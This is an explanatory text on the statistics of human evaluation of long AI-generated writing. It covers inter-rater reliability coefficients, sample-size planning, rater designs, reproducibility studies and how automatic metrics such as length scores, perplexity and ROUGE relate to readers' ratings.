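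Alpha also describes individual ratings, not panel means, which explains many apparent contradictions between alpha and the ICC. In *Grading reflective essays*, three raters scored 77 essays of about 500 words. The ICC was .78, described as substantial, and alpha was .49, described as moderate. The published F value and rater means show that .78 is the ICC for the mean of the three raters. The ICC for a single rater is about .55, close to alpha. In *CWF* (2026), a study of popular science writing, alpha ranged from .741 to .824 and ICC(2,k) from .966 to .979. Averaging the scores of ten raters would be enough to raise a reliability of .741 to .966.

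Agreement figures can also differ because one is for single items and the other is for total scores. *A Confederacy of Models* (2023) reports a linearly weighted kappa of .48 for single items in blind ratings of stories, and a Pearson correlation of .58 for total scores. The correlation ignores differences in how strict each rater is, and adding up items cancels some of the noise, so it should be higher even when the same raters produce both figures on the same day.

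Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, applied 20 coefficients to four datasets. In one dataset, where four raters judged the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies, alpha was .10, the consistency ICC .16 and Finn's coefficient .92. Under a common set of labels, the same ratings could count as slight or almost perfect agreement, depending on the coefficient. Finn's coefficient compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement expected from scores picked at random from the whole scale, so it can be high even when the items hardly differ. The r_wg index in *CWF* works the same way. Such measures can show that raters give similar scores when the range is narrow, but not that the scores separate good texts from better ones.

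When every rater on a panel has scored every long text, the ICC is usually the best main statistic to report, because it has separate forms for the reliability of a single rater's scores and of the panel's mean scores. The mean absolute difference between raters is also useful because it is easy to understand.

### Agreement on a shallow cue

In an ICC, anything that raters respond to in the same way counts as a real difference between texts, even if it has nothing to do with quality. Suppose that in the earlier example, real quality accounts for only .2 of the 1.0 variance in the levels, and the raters' shared preference for long texts accounts for the other .8. Suppose also that quality and length are unrelated. The noise is still .5, so the ICC is still .67. If the raters learned to ignore length, the ICC would fall to .29, but their scores would become more accurate. The correlation between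 one rater's scores and real quality would rise from .37 to .53.

Adding raters would average out noise but not the shared preference for length, so the correlation between the panel mean and real quality could never exceed .45.

Length is a plausible cue. Poženel and colleagues discuss earlier research on why readers often take the length of a Wikipedia article as a sign of quality. According to this research, people assess an article systematically when they are motivated and know the subject, and otherwise use rules of thumb. The lawyers in the JudgmentBench study also preferred longer documents.

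In the game, careful raters agreed more. Across all 24 hints, ICC(2,1) was .56 for the players with the highest scores and .29 for those with the lowest. Poženel and colleagues attribute this to motivation, although a high score may also reflect skill. But the hints had a known order of quality. Stories and essays don't, so high agreement on them could come from careful reading or from raters taking the same shortcut.

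To check whether agreement is tied to length, researchers can remove the part of each score that length predicts and recalculate the ICC. If it drops from .67 to .29, most of the agreement was tied to length. As with the lawyers' choices, this doesn't prove that the raters were biased toward longer texts. Having them score a few pairs in which the longer text only repeats itself would help to test for that bias. Researchers can also recalculate the ICC after adjusting for other cues, such as the number of headings or the raters' guesses about who wrote the text.

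### What a complete ICC report states

A complete report covers the form of the coefficient and the scores behind it. Suppose the town council's three raters have scored 30 briefings by the model and 30 by staff. The report for one criterion could read like this, with invented numbers:

> Three raters each independently scored all 60 briefings from 1 to 5 for whole-text coherence. The comparison of sources uses panel means. A two-way random-effects model in R gave a consistency ICC of .55 for one rater (95% interval .40 to .68) and .78 for the mean of three (.67 to .86). For absolute agreement, the values were .50 and .75. The variances were .60 for texts, .10 for rater severity and .50 for noise, so the standard error of a panel mean, excluding severity, was 0.41 points. Within each source, the consistency ICC for the panel mean was about .72. The raters gave the top score in 14% of their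 ratings.

The share of top scores would reveal any ceiling effect. The ICC within each source shows that the raters could also tell one staff briefing from another.

A study should report the ICC for each criterion, including those with low agreement. The study of answers about back surgery reports a three-rater ICC of .353 for relevance, .445 for clarity and .494 for patient safety, and calls the differences between models on these criteria provisional.

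## Comparing systems when raters disagree

Raters who hardly agree about individual texts can still show that one way of producing them is better than another. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, three people scored stories from 1 to 5, and their structure scores for the same story differed by 0.93 points on average. Krippendorff's alpha was .201, which indicates low agreement, but the panel still clearly rated one set of stories as better structured.

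Singh, Eyasir and colleagues tested whether a model writes a worse story when it learns the requirements bit by bit. They used 160 story requests in six genres. One was for a story about an android maintenance worker who believes she is the last human alive. The story had to address her as "you", contain the phrase "cold silicon dawn", reveal that she is an android and end as she opens a room full of sleeping children. In one condition, the model got the whole request at once. In the other, it wrote a story from the first sentence of the request, then received the remaining requirements one message at a time and responded to each. Only the final story counted. Six small open-weight models (which anyone can download), with 7 to 20 billion parameters, wrote stories for every request in both conditions, producing 960 pairs of stories.

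LLM judges scored all 960 pairs without knowing the model or the condition. The human panel scored 50 pairs, also blind, and could see the request and a checklist of its requirements. Positive numbers in the table indicate a preference for full instructions.

| Criterion | LLM judges, 960 pairs | LLM judges, 180 pairs with equal adherence | Panel, 50 pairs | 95% interval for the panel | Panel's alpha |
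|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and coherence | 0.476 | 0.239 | 0.527 | 0.313 to 0.740 | .201 |
| Craft | 0.248 | 0.000 | 0.460 | 0.240 to 0.673 | .232 |
| Genre effectiveness | 0.225 | −0.133 | 0.347 | 0.080 to 0.607 | .213 |
| Characterisation | 0.054 | −0.233 | 0.193 | −0.013 to 0.397 | .077 |
| Originality | −0.078 | −0.361 | 0.187 | −0.007 to 0.380 | .036 |

Staged instructions also lowered adherence, from .85 to .74 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the structure gap might only mean that a story with a missing ending looks badly built. Singh and colleagues checked this using the 180 pairs in which both stories met the same share of the requirements. The structure gap shrank by half but remained (interval 0.135 to 0.343), while the craft gap disappeared. They suggest, but did not test, that a model that knows the ending from the start can plan for it, whereas one that learns of it in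 the sixth message may just attach it to the story it already has. Pairs with equal adherence may also be unusual in other ways, for instance because the staged story turned out exceptionally well.

That check used only the judges' scores. The human raters could see the checklist, so a missed requirement could have lowered their structure scores through the halo effect, and part of the 0.527 may come from this. The raters were unpaid volunteers. Some of the stories were also very short; three of the six example requests in the paper ask for six sentences.

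The size of the loss depended heavily on the model. The team multiplied adherence by the structure score, rescaled to 0–1, so only stories that do well on both score high on the resulting index. With staged instructions, Gemma 4 12B kept 88% of its index score and Granite 4 H Tiny kept 45%.

### How a clear difference emerges from noisy scores

Each of the three raters scored both stories in every pair, so differences in severity between raters cancel out when the stories are compared. Alpha still counts those differences as error, so it understates how useful these ratings are for comparing the two conditions.

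Singh and colleagues also repeated the analysis after subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores, and got 0.527 again with the same interval. This adds no evidence because, with no scores missing, subtracting the same number from both stories' scores can't change the difference between them. Using the median of the three scores instead of the mean could have changed the result, and it gave 0.600 (0.320 to 0.880).

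Averaging reduces the noise that is left. If a single structure score has a reliability of about .20, the Spearman-Brown rule gives about .43 for the mean of three. That is still too low to rank individual stories, but the study only needed the average difference over 50 pairs. The published interval implies that the pair differences have a standard deviation of about 0.77. The standard error of their average is then

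0.77 / √50 = 0.109

The observed difference of 0.527 is almost five times as large. A cruder count also supports full instructions. The panel mean favoured them in 35 pairs and staged instructions in 10, with 5 ties. If the type of instructions made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 4,000 studies.

For originality, the count was 27 to 18, with 5 ties. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance in almost a quarter of studies. The interval from −0.007 to 0.380 just includes zero, so the data are consistent with anything from no difference to a fairly large one. The LLM judges, unlike the human raters, put the staged stories slightly ahead. More pairs would narrow the interval, but the raters also barely agreed with each other. With an alpha of .036, the reliability of the panel mean is only about .10, so the three raters seem to have had no shared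 idea of which stories were original. A larger study with the same three people might show that they prefer one condition on average without making it any clearer what they were responding to.

### How many pairs a study needs

Mei and colleagues found that researchers who have people evaluate long texts very rarely use a power analysis to choose the sample size, although the calculation takes one line. Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. With the usual 95% interval and a power of 80%, the number of pairs is

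pairs = ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD / difference)²

SD is the standard deviation of the pair differences. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance that the interval will exclude zero. Suppose a team wants to repeat the structure comparison and be able to detect a difference half as large, 0.264 points:

((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.77 / 0.264)² ≈ 67

About 70 pairs is a sensible target, since the 0.77 is itself an estimate. Fewer than 20 would have been enough to detect the full difference of 0.527, but halving the difference quadruples the number of pairs needed.

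The standard deviation for originality is about 0.70, so by the same formula, detecting a true difference of 0.187 would take about 110 pairs. The study had 50, which gave it a little under a one-in-two chance of detecting a difference of that size.

It is better to plan a study around the smallest difference that would matter than around the difference found in a pilot, because a small pilot often looks promising by luck. If the town council would not change its practice for less than a quarter of a point, it should plan a study that can detect a quarter of a point. The standard deviation can come from a pilot, as long as the new study uses the same number of raters per text. With one rater instead of three, the pair differences would be noisier and the study would need more pairs.

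### More texts or more raters

A team that can afford 150 readings has to decide how to spread them. Let T and E again be the variances of the texts' levels and of the noise, and set severity aside for the moment. If k raters read each of n texts, the variance of a system's average score is

T/n + E/(n × k)

Suppose T is .30 and E is .90, so that raters are much noisier than the texts are varied:

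- 50 texts with three raters each: .30/50 + .90/150 = .012
- 150 texts with one rater each: .30/150 + .90/150 = .008

Both designs have 150 ratings, so noise contributes .006 in each. The second design is more precise because it samples three times as many texts. The team would need nine raters per text, or 450 readings, to get down to .008 with only 50 texts. With 50 texts, the figure could not fall below .006 however many raters were added.

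This result is odd because researchers often treat three raters per text as the mark of a careful study. But with only one rater per text, the second design provides no way to calculate agreement, so a reader of the paper can't tell whether the scores reflect anything beyond that rater's mood. And if the same person rates all 150 texts, the result depends on that person's taste.

The effect of taste can be large enough to reverse the comparison. Suppose raters vary in how much they like the system's style, with a variance of just .03. This adds .03 divided by the number of raters in the study:

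| Design | Texts and noise | Taste | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 texts, all read by the same three raters | .012 | .010 | .022 |
| 150 texts, all read by one rater | .008 | .030 | .038 |
| 150 texts, split between three raters | .008 | .010 | .018 |

Splitting the texts among the raters is best on this measure, but it gives no estimate of agreement. As a compromise, all three raters could read the same 20 texts and then 30 different texts each. That is also 150 readings, it covers 110 texts, and the variance from texts and noise is about .010. Twenty shared texts give only a rough estimate of agreement, but that is enough to detect a panel that disagrees about almost everything. When raters split the texts, each rater should still read both texts in every pair they get, so that their severity cancels.

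### Mixed-effects models and resampling

In practice, raters seldom read equal numbers of texts from each system, and this can make one system look better than another. Suppose one rater's scores average 4, another's average 3, and neither sees any difference between systems A and B. If the lenient rater reads 20 of A's texts and 10 of B's, and the harsh rater reads 10 of A's and 20 of B's, A averages 3.67 and B averages 3.33, only because the lenient rater read more of A's texts and the harsh rater read more of B's.

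A mixed-effects model corrects for this by estimating all the influences on a score together:

score = overall mean + system + request − severity + leaning + noise

The difference between systems is the fixed effect, the quantity the researcher wants to know. The other terms are random effects, and the model estimates how much each one varies. Some requests lead to better stories than others, some raters are harsher, and some raters lean towards one system's style. In the example, the model would compare A and B within each rater's scores and find no gap. The model can also handle missing ratings, and there are versions for ordinal scores.

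Researchers omit the leaning term more often than any other, though it has the largest effect on the width of the interval. Omitting it amounts to assuming that a new panel would favour the same system to the same degree, so three raters with a shared quirk can produce a very narrow interval. Even with the term included, three raters provide little information about how much leanings vary among raters in general, and software sometimes estimates that variance as zero. Researchers who want to make claims about readers in general need more than three raters, even if each reads only a few texts.

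Resampling is simpler and makes fewer assumptions. Singh and colleagues had 960 pairs from 160 requests. They drew 160 requests at random with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They kept all six models' pairs for each request drawn, calculated the average difference and repeated the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these averages gives the interval.

They resampled whole requests because the six pairs for one request are not independent. For example, an awkward requirement can cause problems for every model. If the differences for the same request have a correlation of .2, 960 pairs carry only as much information as 480 independent ones. Resampling the pairs one by one would then make the interval too narrow.

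For the human panel, the team resampled the 50 pairs but kept the same three raters every time. The interval from 0.313 to 0.740 therefore shows how much the result might change with other stories, but not with other raters. An interval covering both would be wider.

### Error or taste

All these methods average out disagreement between raters. That makes sense if a story has a quality that raters perceive imperfectly, but if readers want different things from a story, the average may not match any reader's opinion.

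Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe the first view as the long-standing one in machine learning. Researchers who hold it collect several labels for each item, combine them into one, and blame disagreement on careless raters or confusing tasks. They try to reduce disagreement by improving instructions, training raters more and removing unreliable ones. Some evidence supports this approach. Fleisig and colleagues themselves cite a study of machine translation in which detailed instructions increased agreement. In a repeat of a fluency study described below, one rater mistakenly counted factual accuracy as part of fluency, which an extra line in the instructions would probably have prevented.

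Fleisig and colleagues argue against treating every departure from the average as a mistake. A rater far from the mean may know more than the others, and a majority vote then discards the best-informed opinion. Raters' backgrounds can also shape their judgments, but recruiting a panel with a mix of ages and genders doesn't solve the problem, because such traits often predict disagreement poorly. In work on hate speech, people's use of social media and their opinions about online abuse predicted it much better. Even the purpose of a question can change the answer. In one experiment that Fleisig and colleagues cite, people were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited.

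In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) make the most direct case that readers of fiction disagree because their tastes differ. They combined five public datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and described each story by 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and swings in mood. For each reader, they trained a separate model to predict from the differences in these features which of two stories the reader had scored higher. When they grouped readers whose models relied on similar features, two groups emerged. One, mostly non-experts, responded to readability and richness of language, while the other, mostly experts, responded to the development of themes, variety of rhetoric and changes in sentiment. Marco and colleagues conclude that this difference largely explains why some studies find AI fiction better than human fiction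 and others find it worse.

A story's features help to predict a reader's choices, and readers fall into groups, which suggests that their disagreement is not only noise. However, each of the five datasets had its own stories, rating form and kind of reader. For example, business students rated one set of film synopses and literary critics rated another. The business students' dataset alone supplied 68 of the 101 readers. A difference between experts and non-experts could therefore partly be a difference between datasets, because a feature can only predict choices between stories that differ in it. The importance scores also show only that a feature such as sentence length helps to predict a reader's choices, not whether the reader likes long sentences or short ones. The study by Chakrabarty and colleagues is better evidence that the kind of reader matters, because writers and general readers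 judged the same excerpts and came to opposite conclusions, although the general readers hardly agreed with one another.

Someone who regards disagreement as error can object that any careless panel could blame its disagreements on differences in taste. Fleisig and colleagues accept that this is a serious difficulty. Researchers have long used agreement as their main check on quality, and if disagreement is legitimate they need other checks. Fleisig and colleagues mention control items on which no reasonable person would disagree, the time raters take, and whether a rater's answers to related questions are consistent.

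Another check is to have raters score some texts again after a few weeks, which should separate lasting tastes from lapses of attention. Suppose the noise variance in a study is .90 and the average squared difference between a rater's first and second scores is .80. Half of that, .40, is the variance from lapses. The remaining .50 of the noise variance is stable and reflects each rater's lasting likes and dislikes in particular texts. Raters who remember their first scores will look more consistent than they are. A stable difference can also come from a lasting misunderstanding, as with the rater who included accuracy in fluency, so it helps to ask for reasons too.

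Whether disagreement reflects rater error or a difference in taste probably depends on the criterion. If page 12 of a report contradicts page 2, a rater who misses the contradiction has made a mistake. Most items on a checklist for instruction adherence also have right answers, so training should help with both. Training raters until they agree on originality or enjoyment may only teach them the researcher's taste. Structure seems to lie somewhere in between.

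A paper can show differences in taste without new statistics by giving the difference between systems separately for each rater. Differences of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 have the same average as 0.9, 0.8 and −0.1, but the second panel includes someone who slightly prefers the other system. Singh and colleagues' published results combine the three raters' scores before comparing the conditions, so readers can't tell which of these panels theirs resembled. If disagreement reflects taste, three raters are also too few to represent the public. It takes roughly 100 readers to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, what share of the public prefers a system.

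### Repeating whole studies

A standard error describes what would probably happen if someone repeated a study. Repeating it with new raters is a more direct test, but researchers can rarely do so. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) reviewed five years of human evaluations in language technology and estimated that only 5% were repeatable.

In the ReproHum project, laboratories in several countries repeat published evaluations. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023) explains that most of the studies the project considered lacked essential details or had flaws too serious to justify repeating them. The project had planned to reproduce the studies unchanged, but instead it standardised each experiment and then had two laboratories repeat it.

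One of these experiments concerned fluency. In 2022, Tal August and colleagues had two people score 300 computer-generated definitions of scientific terms from 1 to 4. Li, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum #0033-3*, repeated this with two new raters:

| System | Original mean | Repeated mean |
|---|---|---|
| SVM reranker | 3.71 | 3.02 |
| GeDi | 3.20 | 2.40 |
| DExperts | 2.33 | 1.81 |

The ranking stayed the same, and the best system's advantage over each of the others was again statistically significant. However, every score fell by at least half a point, and alpha fell from .63 to .45. The original paper had described the best system's definitions as close to "very" fluent, but the new scores do not support that.

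Li and colleagues suggest several reasons. The first two raters had received some training, but the paper did not describe it, so the new raters had none. One of the original raters had also co-written the study. The new raters had examples and brief instructions, but one still found fluency very ambiguous. Both new raters marked down definitions for stray punctuation, and nobody knows whether the original raters had done so.

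Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-03*, had less success with a different fluency study. They collected new ratings from a wider range of people, from the same people at different times, and with a changed definition of fluency. They concluded that the original study had too few ratings for meaningful comparisons and that its task may have been ambiguous.

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest results so far, covering repeats from 2023 to 2025. It measures the change in scores using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the original and repeated results as a percentage of their mean. For the best system in the fluency study, the scores are 2.71 and 2.02 when the scale is shifted to start at zero. Their standard deviation is about 21% of their mean, and correcting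 for having only two results raises this to 29%. Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10% good, up to about 30% medium, and higher values poor. By those limits, 8 of the 26 evaluations in their table had good reproducibility, 13 medium and 5 poor. A second laboratory also repeated the fluency study, and the coefficient across all three sets of scores was 27%.

A medium value does not necessarily change a study's conclusions. When a study of generated questions for children's stories was repeated, the readability scores fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points, but the three systems kept their order. But in an experiment on rewriting sentences, the system that scored highest for preserving meaning in the original (90 out of 100) scored lowest in the repeat (46). Two laboratories also repeated a comparison of two programs that summarise long documents. One confirmed the original winner, and the other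 found the other program slightly ahead.

Evaluations with more raters tended to be more reproducible, as did those with only two or three possible answers. Comparisons between systems were more reproducible than scores for single outputs, with average coefficients of 16 and 23. Asking raters to count things, such as redundancies or contradicted facts, gave the two worst results in the table. These results come from 26 evaluations whose features overlap, since many of the studies with large panels also used comparisons. Comparisons also owe part of their advantage to their design, because a harsh panel can lower every system's score on a scale, as happened with fluency, but can't make every system lose a comparison.

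Belz and colleagues expect the 2025 round to be the last of its kind, so future repeats will depend more on what researchers write down. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) provides a form for this, the latest version of the Human Evaluation Datasheet. Its five sections cover the paper and its materials, the systems, the sample and the raters, the criteria, and ethics. Researchers complete the criteria section once for each criterion. The form asks separately for the method, result and code of a power calculation. It also asks whether the raters were experts, whether they were paid, whether the researchers already knew them and whether any were authors. Agreement between raters and each rater's agreement with themselves are separate entries. Readers need the second to tell whether raters disagree because they rate inconsistently or because their preferences differ.

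Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form before the experiment, as part of a public plan, and then changing it only if something unforeseen happens. They admit that filling it in takes a while, especially the first time. One question on the form is how the criterion was defined for the raters. Li and colleagues had to repeat the fluency study without knowing that definition, even though the original researchers had answered their questions.

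## Automatic measures of structure and surface compared with readers' ratings

A program that counts words costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result in every laboratory, whereas a new panel of readers may score the same texts quite differently. Researchers rely heavily on such programs. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) examined 102 papers from 2023 that evaluated a text generator, of which 98 used automatic metrics and 59 used human evaluation. Few papers checked whether the two agreed, and researchers gave no reason for using about three quarters of the metrics.

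Some of these metrics are structural, meaning they describe a text's form, such as its length or how repetitive it is. Others compare the text with a reference or with a language model's predictions.

### Length, sections and requirements

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, devised a length score for LongBench-Write, a set of 120 writing requests that each state a word count. If r is the requested length and a the actual length, then

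score for a text that is too long = 100 × (1 − (a/r − 1)/3)

score for a text that is too short = 100 × (1 − (r/a − 1)/2)

Negative results count as 0. For the town council's 2,000-word briefing, the formula gives these scores:

| Actual words | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 − (3.33 − 1)/2 = −0.17 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 − (2 − 1)/2 = 0.50 | 50 |
| 2,060 | 1 − (1.03 − 1)/3 = 0.99 | 99 |
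| 4,000 | 1 − (2 − 1)/3 = 0.67 | 67 |
| 8,000 | 1 − (4 − 1)/3 = 0 | 0 |

A text half as long as requested scores worse than one twice as long as requested, because Bai and colleagues think short texts are more often a problem. *LARFT* (2026) still uses this score, together with a stricter one that counts how many texts come within a set distance of the target length.

A length score does not measure the quality of the writing. When users asked for 4,000 words or more, the 2024 model GPT-4o got 5.6 for length, while an LLM judge told to ignore length gave it 85.3 for quality. Both scores can be right, because an article can be well written but shorter than the user requested. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) labels the same length score "long-horizon structure", which is confusing because the formula contains only two word counts.

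A program can also count sections and check simple requirements, such as whether a keyword appears in chapter 7. It could confirm that the council's briefing has an opening of at most 100 words and ends with a list of dates, but it would not detect that the dates belong to the wrong plan. Two stories can also meet the same share of their requirements and still differ in structure, as happened in the experiment with staged instructions.

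### Repetition, vocabulary and sentence patterns

A program can measure repetition by moving a three-word window along a text and counting how many of the sequences, called trigrams, have already occurred. "The sea was calm and the sea was grey" contains seven trigrams. One of them, "the sea was", occurs a second time, so the repetition rate is 1/7, or 14%.

The same sentence has six different words out of nine, which gives a lexical diversity of .67. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, because words like "the" keep coming back. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, therefore use a corrected version called EAD, for expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams. It divides the number of different words by the number one would expect from random draws:

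expected different words = V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C)

V is the size of the vocabulary and C is the length of the text. The formula treats "lighthouse" as just as likely as "the", so it predicts very few repeats. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, it predicts about 984 different words in a text of 1,000 words and 2,855 in one of 3,000. If a writer uses 450 different words in the first 1,000 and 1,050 in the first 3,000, the plain ratio of different words to total words falls from .45 to .35, and EAD falls from .46 to .37. The correction therefore has very little effect on texts the length of a story, although Tutone and colleagues call EAD independent of length.

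A sentence-pattern template is a grammatical pattern that keeps recurring in a text, regardless of the words used. For example, "The old man closed the door" and "The young girl opened the window" have the same pattern of article, adjective, noun, verb, article, noun. The template rate is the share of words that belong to at least one template, and templates-per-token is the average number of templates that each word belongs to. A third measure, CR-POS, is the size of the text's whole sequence of grammatical labels divided by its size after zip-style compression. Repetitive grammar compresses well, so it gets a high value. Long texts also tend to get high values, because their later parts have more earlier material to match.

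### Predictability, continuity and overlap

Perplexity measures how well a language model can predict a text word by word (strictly, token by token). If the model gives the actual words the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If every word had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model had to choose between 20 equally likely words each time. Researchers disagree on what a high value means. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, treat perplexity as a measure of fluency, so a high value is a fault. Tutone and colleagues use it as a stand-in for surprise, which is a merit in a story. A text stuck in a loop is easy to predict, so its perplexity is low, which counts as excellent if perplexity measures fluency.

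Measures of entity-based coherence track people and things through a text. A program makes a grid with a row for each sentence and a column for each person or thing. Each cell records whether that person or thing is the sentence's subject, its object, in another role or absent. The program then calculates how often each kind of change occurs from one row to the next. If every character disappears after one sentence, the text probably lacks coherence.

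Marco and colleagues included such a grid in their models of readers' choices, along with the similarity in meaning between neighbouring sentences. Neighbouring sentences were less similar in the human stories that experts preferred, perhaps because these readers enjoy less predictable steps between sentences.

ROUGE measures overlap with a reference text. If the reference is "the keeper lit the lamp" and the model writes "the lamp lit the keeper", ROUGE-1, which compares single words, gives a perfect score of 1. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. In this example the series is "the … lit the", three words out of five, so the score is 0.6.

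### Shuffling the paragraphs

A reader can test for the main blind spot with any story and a pair of scissors. Here is one with four short paragraphs:

1. Mara found a brass key in the lighthouse.
2. The key opened a chest of old letters.
3. The letters named the man who had sunk the ship.
4. The man confessed to the police.

In the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the man confesses before anyone has opened the chest, and the story ends with a discovery that no longer matters. It still has 32 words, 22 of them different. The formulas imply the following for a shuffled story of any length:

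| Measure | Effect of shuffling |
|---|---|
| Length score, section count | None |
| Lexical diversity, EAD | None |
| ROUGE-1 | None |
| Average difference in meaning between all pairs of sentences (SBERT-Div) | None, since every pair is still there |
| Repeated trigrams, templates | Almost none; only sequences that cross a paragraph break change |
| ROUGE-L | Some, in either direction if the reference tells a different story |
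| Perplexity | Usually rises, because paragraphs now begin in unexpected places |
| Entity grid, similarity of neighbouring sentences | Usually worse |

In the original order, each of Mara's sentences shares a noun with the next (key, letters, man). After the shuffle, no neighbouring sentences share a noun. Shuffling the paragraphs of a real story would have a smaller effect, because most neighbouring sentences are in the same paragraph and stay together. The human stories in one collection average 1,439 words and 33 paragraphs. At 15 words per sentence, a story of that length has about 95 pairs of neighbouring sentences, and shuffling can separate only the 32 pairs that cross a paragraph break.

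Detecting shuffled text is also an easy test for a metric. If a report gives two different costs for the same bridge, correcting the error would hardly change any value in the table. A novel that deliberately tells its story out of order may also get a worse score for it.

### Testing a metric against raters

A metric's formula can show what it ignores, but only readers can tell us whether what it does measure matters to them. Researchers usually test this by correlating the metric's scores with readers' ratings, which they do in two ways. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) describes both for HANNA, a collection of 1,056 stories. For each of 96 prompts, ten systems and one person each wrote a story, and three crowdworkers rated every story on six criteria.

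The story-level correlation shows whether the metric can be used to pick the better of two stories. It compares the metric's ranking of the ten machine-written stories for each prompt with the raters' ranking, then averages the results over all 96 prompts. The system-level correlation shows whether the metric can be used to pick the better system. It averages each system's scores over the prompts first, then compares the metric's ten averages with the raters'.

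The study tested 72 metrics. Their Kendall correlation with readers' ratings, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was mostly below .50 for single stories and often below .30. For systems it was mostly between .40 and .70. Without ties, .40 means that 70% of pairs are in the same order, and .70 means 85%.

Metrics correlate better with readers' ratings of systems than of single stories because averaging 96 stories removes most of the noise. But the system-level figures come from only ten systems, some of them much worse than others, and ranking the worst one last raises a metric's correlation a good deal. When Chhun and colleagues removed the weakest few, the correlations for most criteria dropped considerably. Two metrics with some of the highest system-level correlations were among the poorest at identifying which of two systems was significantly better.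 All ten systems are now obsolete, and the best of them was GPT-2, so these results can't show how well the metrics would separate today's systems, which are much closer in quality.

### How unreliable ratings limit the correlation

A weak correlation may be the raters' fault. Suppose a perfect metric gave every story its exact level, the average score from a very large number of raters. The mean of a small panel is that level plus some leftover error. The error has nothing to do with the metric, so it adds nothing to what the two have in common. It does spread the panel means more widely, and a correlation divides by that spread. If R is the reliability of the panel mean, the levels vary √R times as much as the panel means do (in standard deviations), and therefore

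correlation with panel mean = correlation with true level × √R

A perfect metric has a correlation of 1 with the true level, so √R is the ceiling. The average ICCs that Chhun and colleagues report for their three raters give these ceilings for single stories:

| Criterion | Reliability of panel mean | Ceiling | Best of 72 metrics (Pearson) | Best divided by ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | .48 | .69 | .43 | .61 |
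| Coherence | .29 | .54 | .38 | .71 |
| Empathy | .34 | .58 | .33 | .56 |
| Surprise | .28 | .53 | .33 | .62 |
| Engagement | .46 | .68 | .43 | .63 |
| Complexity | .56 | .75 | .59 | .79 |

The best metrics look much better in the last column than in the one before it. For coherence, the best metric was simply the rate of repeated trigrams. Some of the improvement is due to chance, because the best of 72 metrics usually does well partly by luck. The ceilings are also rough estimates. The 95% interval for the reliability of the coherence ratings runs from .10 to .48, which puts the ceiling between .32 and .69.

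Coming close to the ceiling wouldn't prove that a metric measures quality either. If all raters favour long stories, a word count could correlate strongly with their ratings.

### Two hundred stories and seven metrics

In the most recent test on stories, Tutone and colleagues took 100 human stories from a Reddit writing forum and had five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) write 20 each. Readers who did not know the source of each story rated it from 1 to 5 on overall creativity and ten related qualities, such as originality, surprise and elaboration (richness of detail).

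The readers rated the human and AI stories similarly, with average creativity scores of 3.16 and 3.27. The AI stories scored significantly higher only on elaboration (3.54 against 3.17) and authenticity (3.50 against 3.27), and the human stories averaged higher only on surprise. The two groups of stories came from different prompts, which may explain some of the differences.

The seven metrics were EAD, the three template measures, perplexity, SBERT-Div and the Creativity Index, which is high when few of a story's word sequences appear in a huge collection of web text. Most of the 77 correlations between metrics and ratings were between −.2 and .2. The Creativity Index correlated at .07 with rated creativity and at no more than .11 with any other rating. Perplexity correlated at −.23 with effectiveness, so readers slightly preferred the more predictable stories. The strongest positive correlation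 was .29, between CR-POS and elaboration.

How much of this weakness comes from the panel? The team collected 441 ratings from 115 people, an average of 2.21 per story, so some stories had only one or two readers. The paper gives no figure for their agreement. The Spearman-Brown rule can at least show what different levels of agreement would mean:

| Reliability of one reader | Reliability of 2.21 readers | Ceiling | .07 corrected | .29 corrected |
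|---|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | .10 | .32 | .22 | .90 |
| .10 | .20 | .44 | .16 | .65 |
| .20 | .36 | .60 | .12 | .49 |
| .40 | .60 | .77 | .09 | .38 |

A single-reader reliability of about .20 would be in line with other story studies. Noise would then lower every correlation by roughly 40%, so a metric with an observed correlation of .29 might be moderately useful. The Creativity Index stays weak in every row. Its correlation of .07 is an estimate from 200 stories, with a 95% interval of about −.07 to .21, but even .21 would rise only to .35 after correction for a ceiling of .60. The ratings can't be pure noise, since an LLM judge's elaboration scores correlated modestly with them.

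Translation is another possible explanation, besides unreliable raters. Of the 115 participants, 105 were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in English or in a language model's Italian translation. If many chose Italian and the team ran the metrics on the English originals, as seems likely, the metrics measured sentences those readers never saw. Gemini also translated the human stories, which may have made them sound more like the AI ones.

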